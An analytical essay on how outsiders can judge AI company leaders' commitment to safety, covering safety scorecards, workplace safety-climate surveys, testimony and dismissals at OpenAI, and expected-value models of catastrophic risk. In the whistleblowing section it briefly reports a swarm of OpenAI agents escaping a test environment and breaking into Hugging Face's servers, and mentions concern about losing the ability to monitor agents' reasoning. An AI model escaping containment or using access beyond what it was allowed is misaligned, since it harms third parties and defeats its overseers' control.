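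*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a project based at Stanford, reports more about its reliability. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Two researchers scored each company separately on each indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Companies averaged about 31 points before they had a chance to respond, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect. The institute's experts would probably agree less often, because grading a company's plan for controlling superhuman AI is much harder than deciding whether it has disclosed its data sources.

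### Credit for disclosure

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't answer took the bottom four. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. This may be partly because companies with good practices are keener to describe them. But the answers also gave the experts evidence they would otherwise have lacked, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

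Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The institute calls this "the FLI's superintelligence statement" in its grading sheet. A leader could be fully committed to safety and still think a prohibition unworkable, so the indicator partly measures agreement with the institute. But a chief executive who signs is asking governments to ban something the company may be trying to build, which is riskier than giving a general warning. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's signed.

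Neither indicator can explain much of Anthropic's lead. If an expert weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, each would make up 1/60 of the overall score, and getting an A instead of an F on one of them would add 4/60, or about 0.07. But the two indicators could account for Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither, so the order of these two companies isn't meaningful.

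Disclosure affects many of the other indicators too. The institute admits companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. It can't check most of their claims, so it assumes official reports are truthful. It leaves out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely reveal it. It also says its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. That is a serious omission for anyone using the grades to judge commitment, because culture affects what a company does when no published policy applies.

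As with the White House scores, a company can raise its grade by improving its paperwork. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) listed ways companies could improve future scores "with relatively modest effort", and advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. A year later, Anthropic was one of two companies that had published one. This was a small success for the institute, because employees and outsiders can now read the policy, whether or not its rules changed.

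In 2026, the Future of Life Institute used the same phrase about modest effort above a list in which it asks Anthropic to restore its pause pledge and xAI to build a substantial safety team. Either step would take a great deal of effort, and a company that took it would deserve a better grade.

Wan and colleagues sent companies preliminary scores on their transparency index. Companies then clarified or updated their disclosures, and the average score rose by 9.7 points out of 100, with AI21 Labs gaining 19. The researchers conclude that scores on the index depend considerably on the effort companies put in. That is reasonable for a transparency index, but the same gain would be harder to justify on a safety index.

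Mistral, which came last, raised a different objection. It told AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Some indicators do fit such models badly, since a company can't easily stop users from removing a watermark or a safeguard. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models and scored more than twice as high. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework, even though it agreed to publish one when it signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024. If anything, a company has more reason to plan a model's release carefully when it can't recall the model afterward.

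The institute says that the ratings of the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulations rather than the companies' own choices. Obeying the law may make a model safer, but it is weak evidence of what a company would voluntarily give up for safety.

### How other scorecards rank the same companies

Three other scorecards cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SaferAI, the French nonprofit behind the framework study by Stelling and colleagues, also published ratings of companies' frameworks in July 2025. AI Lab Watch, run by Stein-Perlman (2025), tracks what companies do to avert an existential catastrophe and was last updated in September 2025. The Stanford index covers transparency in general, including energy use and the treatment of data workers.

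| Scorecard | Date | What it grades | Order of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Safety practices in six domains | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| SaferAI | July 2025 | Safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Stein-Perlman | July 2025 | Actions against existential catastrophe | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Wan and colleagues | December 2025 | Public disclosure | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |

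All four put Anthropic first of the three, but they are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and much of the evidence from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in the existential safety domain. The Stanford ranking is better corroboration. Anthropic ranked first there even though it didn't submit a report and the researchers had to search for its disclosures themselves, while OpenAI and Google prepared their own reports. However, OpenAI ranked first in the study of the White House commitments.

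The scores are much harder to compare than the rankings. AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. Its creator, Stein-Perlman, wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers but thought them much better than nothing. One reader asked him what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. SaferAI's scale has clearer endpoints. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, and 100% if it has carried out the precautions in an exemplary way. Anthropic's 35% from SaferAI still can't be compared with its 27% from AI Lab Watch, or with a letter grade such as C+.

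### Scope, weight and measurement

Investors have the same difficulty with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies and found that the correlations between pairs of agencies averaged only 0.54, ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. They traced the disagreement to three causes:

- **Scope.** One agency counts lobbying and another ignores it.
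- **Weight.** Both count lobbying, but it makes up 5% of one rating and 30% of the other.
- **Measurement.** Both count lobbying equally, but one looks at which bills the company endorsed in public and the other at what it spent on lobbyists.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company seemed to affect its scores on particular topics. The institute's experts could easily be influenced in the same way. For example, an expert who thinks well of Anthropic may read an ambiguous passage in its framework generously. Because the experts give one letter for a whole domain, nobody can tell where this happened.

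Nobody has done the same calculation for AI scorecards, but the causes of some of their disagreements are visible. Google's place above OpenAI in the Stanford index seems to come from the index's scope. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI 60% and Google 20% on disclosures about risks, and 80% and 40% on safeguards built into the model. Google made up the difference in other categories, such as how it acquires training data (33% to OpenAI's 8%) and access to its models (50% to 0%). Someone worried about catastrophe could reasonably ignore those categories, and would then rank OpenAI higher.

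The difference in scores on planning for extreme risks looks more like a disagreement about measurement. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning, against 14% for Anthropic and 0% for OpenAI. The institute's experts found that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy, and gave Google DeepMind the lowest grade of the three for existential safety. Scope also explains part of the difference, because the existential safety grade covers technical research and support for outside researchers as well. But Stein-Perlman evidently saw more of a plan at Google DeepMind than the experts did.

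The scorecards' different dates also make them harder to compare. In July 2025 SaferAI rated Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, by 22% to 20%. SaferAI's founder said that Google did good safety research but made few solid commitments. A year later the institute's experts put Google DeepMind ahead, with a C to Meta's C-. Both companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime, so both rankings could have been right.

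When scorecards differ in scope or weight, a reader can choose the domains that matter and average only those scores. Differences in measurement are harder to resolve because someone has to go back to the evidence and decide who read it correctly. Even if all four scorecards agreed perfectly, they would still share some omissions. None includes a survey of a company's employees, who are in the best position to know whether its managers follow the policies they publish.

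## Evidence from staff about leaders' conduct

Staff may know things about their leaders' conduct that companies don't publish. For example, an engineer at a frontier developer may know that a vice president refused the safety team's request for two more weeks of testing, that the colleague who made the request lost half her team the next spring, and that another colleague was promoted after launching on time.

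Any one employee sees only part of leaders' conduct. Someone who trains models may never learn why a launch was delayed, and a researcher whose bad proposal was rejected may blame the chief executive's indifference to safety. Researchers who study factories and oil rigs deal with this problem by asking the whole workforce the same questions.

### Safety climate questionnaires

The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980, with a 40-item questionnaire for workers at 20 industrial organisations in Israel. *A Model for Promoting Occupational Safety and Health in Taiwan's Hospitals* lists the eight subjects it covered, including managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of safe conduct on promotion, and the effect of the required pace of work on safety. Workers at the same organisation tended to give similar answers, and inspectors tended to rate safety programmes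 as more effective at organisations with higher average scores.

Zohar and Luria (2005) wrote a later version with separate questions about top management and the worker's own supervisor. Workers rate 16 statements about top management from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Four of them would need little rewriting for an AI company, and the right-hand column gives invented versions:

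| Top management in this plant... | Top management in this company... |
|---|---|
| is strict about working safely when work falls behind schedule | keeps to the planned safety tests when a launch is late |
| quickly corrects any safety hazard, even if it's costly | fixes a failed safeguard even if a product has to go offline |
| considers a person's safety behavior when promoting people | promotes people who have raised sound objections to a release |
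| gives safety personnel the power they need | lets the safety team stop a release |

The average rating is the level of the climate, and the standard deviation shows how much workers disagree. Suppose everyone at one company gives top management a 3, while at a second company half the staff give it a 5 and half give it a 1. Both averages are 3, but the product teams at the second company may be happy with management because the safety teams lose every argument.

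Zohar and Luria surveyed 3,952 production workers at 36 plants, with a response rate of 88%. The reliability of a plant's average was 0.77. The averages also correlated at 0.46 with the scores a safety inspector gave the plants over the next three months, which is some evidence of validity.

They also found that staff can rate their supervisor and top management quite differently. Among work groups whose rating of their supervisor differed widely from the company's rating of top management, 84% rated the supervisor higher. An AI researcher who praises "management" may likewise be praising a conscientious team leader, which would be weak evidence about the chief executive.

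### Whether a poor climate predicts accidents

Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of earlier studies. Across 421 groups of workers, those with better safety climates tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of -0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. The correlation for individual workers' opinions was only -0.14, probably in part because one person's answers contain more noise than a group's average. Group-level ratings of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of -0.36 with accidents, but that figure is based on only three studies and 80 groups.

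Many studies count accidents from before the survey, so the accidents may have caused the low ratings. A crew that has just watched a colleague lose a finger will probably give its managers lower ratings. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) therefore separated studies that measured climate before injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. The correlation between a group's climate and its later injuries was -0.24, and the correlation between injuries and later climate was -0.29, so each predicts the other. Beus and colleagues describe the second link as stronger, but the margins of error overlap almost completely.

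Staff ratings of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries better than safety climate as a whole did, with a correlation of -0.30. This was the only aspect of climate examined by Beus and colleagues whose link with later injuries was consistent across studies. Climate's link with later injuries weakened when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so last year's survey may be a poor guide to a company that has since reorganised.

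None of these correlations proves that better management prevents accidents. Old machinery could injure workers and also convince them that their managers don't care.

### From common injuries to rare disasters

Injuries such as cut hands and sprained backs are frequent enough to count, but a catastrophe caused by AI would have no such record of earlier cases. A closer comparison is *Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010), which studied spills, fires and property damage at 62 sites of a manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. It compared 7,728 employees' survey answers with each site's incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. The worst incidents, such as those causing more than $150,000 of damage, were too rare to analyse.

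Results for less serious incidents were mixed. Sites whose staff reported good routine housekeeping had fewer moderately serious environmental incidents the following year, with a correlation of -0.42. The questions closest to what someone would ask about an AI leader had almost no correlation with those incidents. The correlation was -0.04 for whether site management focused on process safety in its audits, and 0.06 for whether operators could shut equipment down when a safety device failed. Payne and colleagues calculated 96 correlations with environmental incidents, of which seven were statistically significant, and about five would be by chance. However, all 62 sites had the same top management, so the study could not have detected the effect of a better or worse chief executive.

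In March 2010, a month before the oil rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, the risk specialists Lloyd's Register examined the safety culture on that rig and three others for their owner, Transocean. According to Energy Voice, relaying The New York Times, 43% of workers across the four rigs feared reprisals for reporting problems, and about 54% did on Deepwater Horizon. This fear was not apparent from the rig's injury record. Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* quotes a Transocean spokesperson who said that the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident.

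If the four crews were about the same size, an average of 39% of workers on the other three rigs feared reprisals, and none of those rigs blew up. The survey was a good reason to inspect Deepwater Horizon first, but nobody could have predicted the explosion from it. People also remember this survey because of the explosion, and forget any surveys with equally bad results that weren't followed by a disaster.

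Therefore, although the statistics don't establish it, climate surveys plausibly give some warning of disasters. If staff are afraid to report a problem, the people who could stop a disaster may not hear about it, whether the problem is a leaking valve or a model that evades its developer's control.

### Boeing's managers and staff

In 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Congress ordered an expert review of safety at aircraft makers that do some certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The panel, which focused on Boeing, read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, drew on seven surveys, and interviewed over 250 people. Its 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

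Boeing's safety procedures reflected the international and FAA frameworks, so a reviewer who compared only the documents would have been fairly satisfied. But employees found the procedures confusing, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. To protect staff from pressure, Boeing had reorganised the unit that does the FAA's work. The panel thought this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* quotes the panel's finding of "significant skepticism" among employees about whether the new safety system would last.

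A disagreement between managers and staff doesn't by itself show who is right. But staff are the better witnesses on retaliation, because they know what happened to colleagues who reported faults, whereas executives know how those colleagues were supposed to be treated under the company's procedure.

### No comparable survey of AI companies

Neither frontier developers nor outside groups appear to have published a safety climate survey of the developers' staff. The nearest equivalent is a 2026 petition that asked the US government to pace AI development. One signer, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that they came from 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

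A petition reveals very little about the views of people who didn't sign it. Suppose 88% of a company's staff answer a survey and 60% of them distrust their leaders on safety. Whatever the other 12% think, between 53% and 65% of all staff distrust their leaders. But if 9% of staff sign a petition, the share who agree with it could be anything from 9% to 100%. The petition also concerned government policy, so someone who admires their chief executive could sign it because they both want a slowdown.

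A proper survey would be cheap, but the company shouldn't run it. Zohar and Luria's team supervised the sessions, collected the anonymous forms on the spot, and made sure that managers couldn't find out who had taken part. AI companies have another problem, because many of their employees own shares. Unlike a machine operator rating a plant's managers, an engineer whose savings are in company stock has a reason to give managers a 4 instead of a 2 if the company is going to publish the results.

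### The case against Sam Altman

Without surveys, outsiders depend on individual testimony, much of which concerns Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated him for The New Yorker, drawing on memos by Ilya Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei had taken while working at OpenAI. Semafor quotes them describing the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Tech Brew, one of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of Altman's consistent patterns of behaviour, the first of which is "Lying". Amodei wrote that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

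The most useful allegation concerns a clause in OpenAI's charter that Amodei had championed. It would make OpenAI stop competing with a rival that came closer to building human-level AI safely, and help it instead. Keeping this clause was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had received the power to veto any merger with such a rival. Anyone with the contract can check this allegation, so it is much better evidence than a general complaint about character.

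Both men now run competitors of OpenAI, which gives them a reason to think badly of Altman. But they wrote these documents before they left, when they had less to gain commercially. They could still have been losing an internal argument at the time, which would have made their notes less neutral.

Sworn evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI both supports and weakens the memos. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman for the board's independent directors. He also said that most of its supporting material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. Much of the memo should therefore count as Murati's testimony rather than as independent support for her account. Amodei's notes are more independent, since he left OpenAI nearly three years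 before Sutskever wrote the memo.

Altman disputes some of this. He says Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, never fired him, although The New Yorker reports that colleagues there tried to push him out. He also told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The remark about vibes may be an honest disagreement about methods, but the one about projects is too vague to answer a charge of neglect.

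The allegations that Altman lied make his statements and promises weaker evidence of his commitment to safety, and outsiders have little else to go on. Even if all of them are true, they wouldn't show that he is careless about catastrophe, because a dishonest leader could still be terrified of it. An independent investigation into the allegations behind his brief removal in 2023 could have settled some of these questions, but it produced no written report.

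### Public resignations and who makes them

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the AI industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that he had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

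That remark is more informative than the accusation of gambling, which an outsider could have made from reading the news. From what he had seen inside two companies, Coxon believed his colleagues had the motive but doubted their persistence. A description of a particular decision that went the wrong way would have been even stronger evidence.

Anthropic had not responded as a company by the following day, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the risk from current models was low. Hubinger felt able to write this weeks before the share sale, which counts in favour of Anthropic's safety climate. It would be stronger evidence if he had criticised a named executive, since warning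 about extinction is close to company policy. Amodei's broader answer was his call for the whole industry to slow down.

People who resign publicly are a small and unusual group. Most people who leave say nothing, and most who stay have shares, friendships and careers to protect. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees. At the first, 5% think their leaders are reckless, and a tenth of those say so publicly. At the second, 20% think so, but only one in fifty of those is willing to say so publicly. The first company has five public critics and the second has four, even though four times as many people at the second think their leaders are reckless.

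Recruitment also distorts the count. A company that hires people who fear extinction will lose some of them over that fear, as State of AI points out, while a company that hires people who find the idea silly may never have a resignation like Coxon's. Anthropic has had at least two such resignations in 2026, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who led research on its safeguards and left in February warning that "the world is in peril". These resignations do not show that Meta's staff are more content with their leaders' caution.

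Quiet departures are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which handles catastrophic risks, lost two heads in less than a year. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the company moved Aleksander Mądry to other research in July 2024, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by the following spring to work on healthcare applications. OpenAI announced neither change. Candela said he wanted to get back to building things, and that may have been his only reason.

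### Whistleblowing and the dismissals at OpenAI

Staff are more likely to speak up if they trust the company's whistleblowing rules. OpenAI now publishes its policy, but until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and threatened to take the vested shares of those who refused. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them and said it had never taken anyone's shares, but such a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

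In early October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR after a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that METR published a detailed account of the incident in late August.

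The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Their joint letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

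OpenAI said in a statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints at length, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

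Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. All three researchers had openly criticised the company or the industry for some time without losing their jobs. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. So criticism alone probably didn't get them fired. They may also not know everything the investigation found.

Other evidence favours the researchers. OpenAI removed three people central to outside scrutiny of its models at the same time, and it has not said publicly what the additional breach was. It had also treated such cases as leaks before. In April 2024, it reportedly dismissed two researchers, one from the Superalignment team, without making clear what they had allegedly leaked (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

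Both accounts could be partly true. An evaluator needs information that a company would prefer to keep private, so anyone at the company who works closely with an evaluator will sooner or later come near the limits of a confidentiality policy. Managers could then enforce the policy strictly, either to get rid of an awkward researcher or because there was a real leak. To tell which reason applied, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI also fires people who share similar details with a supplier or a customer.

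California's 2025 statute forbids frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to deal with it. That protection does not cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside safety groups. They don't know which conversation OpenAI objected to, so the cautious ones will say less to everyone. If employees make fewer complaints in 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether OpenAI's leaders have become more careful or its staff have become more reluctant to complain. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting an independent lawyer read the investigation and publish a judgement on whether it justified the dismissals, without revealing sensitive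 details.

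## The expected cost of a small difference in judgement

The evidence from leaders' statements, spending, promises, grades and staff supports, at best, small differences between them. An argument about expected value gives outsiders a reason to measure those differences anyway. It has three premises:

1. Leaders differ slightly in how much risk they accept, even if all of them sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe.
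2. This difference slightly changes the probability of a catastrophe.
3. A catastrophe would be an enormous loss.

The conclusion is that a small difference between leaders makes a large difference to the expected loss:

expected difference = (change in the probability of catastrophe) × (size of the loss).

An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that a rowing boat sinks and drowns the two people in it adds 0.002 expected deaths, while the same increase in the chance that everyone alive dies adds 8.2 million.

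Arthur Compton, who helped run the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to set a limit of this kind. Some of the project's physicists feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reports that Compton said he would stop if the chance of destroying the earth came out above about three in a million. With today's population, that chance amounts to about 24,600 expected deaths. A colleague with a limit of six in a million would have seemed to hold nearly the same view, but would have accepted another 24,600 expected deaths.

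### Two leaders and twenty releases

Suppose Erin and Felix run similar AI companies, and both sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe. Each makes 20 major releases. Erin accepts a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per release and Felix accepts 0.2%. (All the inputs in this example are illustrative.) If p is the risk per release and n is the number of releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

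This is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 1.98%, for Erin and 1 − 0.998^20, or about 3.92%, for Felix. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, the gap of 1.94 percentage points amounts to about 159 million expected deaths. That figure is an average over many possible futures in which no catastrophe happens and a few in which one kills everyone.

At least two things reduce that figure. First, a rival might release an equally dangerous model whatever Erin decides. If there is a 25% chance that this company's choices are decisive, 40 million expected deaths remain. Second, an observer has to infer Erin's and Felix's limits from an imperfect score. If the score's reliability is 0.3, about 12 million remain.

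The compounding formula treats the releases as independent. But if every release relies on the same safety technique, and the only uncertainty is whether it works, a company that survives its first release will survive them all. The total risks then stay at 0.1% and 0.2%, and the discounted gap falls from 12 million to 615,000. The true gap is probably between these two figures, since successive models share many methods but also gain new abilities.

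Compounding also makes a small difference in caution less useful in the very long run, because Erin mostly delays the catastrophe if she never lowers the risk she accepts. The gap between the two leaders is widest after about 693 releases, when Erin has a 50% chance of having caused a catastrophe and Felix has a 75% chance. After 2,000 releases, the chances are 86% and 98%.

### Why an unreliable score shrinks the gap

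Suppose ten leaders have identical judgement and a scorecard ranks them on noise alone. One will still come top and another bottom, but the best estimate of the real gap between them is zero. If the scorecard had no noise, the best estimate would be the whole measured gap. In between, the usual estimate is

real gap = reliability × measured gap.

On average, the gap between two scores contains the same share of noise as the scores overall. If Erin's and Felix's scores imply that they accept risks of 0.1% and 0.2%, their real limits are more likely to be around 0.135% and 0.165%.

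This discount corrects only for noise, so a score with low validity should be discounted further. Some critics doubt that any score of leaders' judgement deserves even 0.3.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The original result was 12 million.

| Input | Original | Low | High | Result at low | Result at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per release (Erin, Felix) | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.0001%, 0.0002% | 1%, 2% | 12,300 | 92 million |
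| Number of releases | 20 | 5 | 50 | 3.1 million | 29 million |
| Chance of being decisive | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 480,000 | 24 million |
| Reliability of the score | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 million | 32 million |
| Deaths in a catastrophe | 8.2 billion | 1 million | 8.2 billion | 1,500 | 12 million |

The size of the catastrophe and the risk per release affect the result most, mainly because people disagree about them by factors of thousands. Reliability matters less, since it can't plausibly vary by more than a factor of about ten. Felix accepts exactly twice Erin's risk throughout the first row, yet the result ranges from 12,300 to 92 million. So an observer who knows only that one leader is twice as careful as another knows very little about how much the difference matters.

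### Rare outcomes and ordinary conduct

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, a 0.1% chance of killing a million and a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths are 10, 1,000 and 820,000, respectively. A leader who eliminated the first two risks would cut the total by about 0.1%, while one who let the chance of extinction rise from 0.01% to 0.02% would roughly double it.

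Good conduct in ordinary decisions is therefore weak evidence about tail risk. A leader may respond well to data leaks, lawsuits and offensive chatbots for ten years without facing a decision like one that could cause a catastrophe. Even a good record on major releases reveals little. If an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to resemble Erin or Felix, 20 releases without a catastrophe raise the probability of Erin from 50% to only 50.5%. Reaching 75% would take about 1,100 such releases, and a leader like Felix would have an 89% chance of causing a catastrophe before completing that many.

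Leaders can't learn much about tiny probabilities from experience either, so they depend on arguments, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability of disaster is really giving the probability if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

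In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. They consider one in a thousand an optimistic error rate. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

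The same correction can eliminate the difference between Erin and Felix. Suppose each relies on a safety team's estimate, and the real risk is 2% whenever the team's argument is flawed. If Felix's team is wrong 5% of the time, his real risk per release is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 2%, or 0.29%. If Erin's team is wrong 10% of the time, hers is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 2%, which is also 0.29%. Erin's stricter limit doesn't make her risk lower than Felix's, because her team is wrong more often. Anyone comparing leaders' judgement should therefore ask how they check their risk estimates as well as how much risk they say they would accept.

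### Weitzman's fat tails

Economists studying climate change have argued at length about rare disasters. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that ignorance about probabilities makes extreme outcomes more likely than standard models assume. If people know the average and spread of a bell curve, the chance of an outcome five standard deviations above the average is 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from five observations, they may underestimate it. To allow for that, they have to use a different curve, called Student's t, which raises the chance to about 1 in 270.

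Student's t distribution has a fat tail, which means that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed curve for global warming. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming, but the chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed curve and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. Evidence about moderate warming would hardly help anyone choose between them.

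Weitzman combined fat tails with the common assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. In the worst outcomes, consumption falls almost to zero, so an extra dollar becomes extremely valuable. If the tail is fat enough, the expected value of an extra dollar after a catastrophe is infinite, and society should give up nearly all its income to make catastrophe less likely. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

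Pindyck objects that a dollar's value can become very high but not infinite, and that the theorem fails once that value has an upper limit. We can use his formulas to calculate how much the limit matters. The table shows the expected value of an extra dollar, relative to a value of 1 without warming, at the lower of his two settings for risk aversion.

| Warming beyond which a dollar stops gaining value | Thin tail | Fat tail |
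|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed curve justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, as Pindyck says it can. But the last column also supports Weitzman's reply to his critics. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he accepted that analysts can easily remove the infinity, but the finite answer then depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set.

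Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that Weitzman's assumptions are too strong because they imply that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a hit is 1 in 10^20. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their enormous expected cost wouldn't affect what anyone should do.

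This last point applies to AI leaders. If a catastrophe is equally likely whether Erin or Felix runs the company, choosing between them doesn't change the expected loss, however large it is. The dismal theorem matters less here, because counting only people now alive limits the loss to 8.2 billion deaths. For people who also count future generations, the estimate will depend heavily on how many they include.

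Critics of Weitzman also hoped that governments could wait, learn and change course. He replied that about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there a century later. AI companies are better placed in that they can switch off a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall one that thieves or the public have already copied.

### Jones's estimates of worthwhile spending

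In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) avoids infinities by valuing each prevented death at about $10 million, as US agencies do. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

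If s is the share of national income that a country should spend on reducing the risk, Jones's basic formula is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

His cautious inputs are an effectiveness of 0.01 (spending 1% more cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level), a risk of 1%, and a life valued at 180 times a person's annual consumption. Multiplying them gives 1.8%.

The full model gives larger numbers. Its baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending could in principle eliminate half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share of output to spend falls to 8.3% if the original risk is halved, and rises to 29.5% if we also value as many future people as are alive today.

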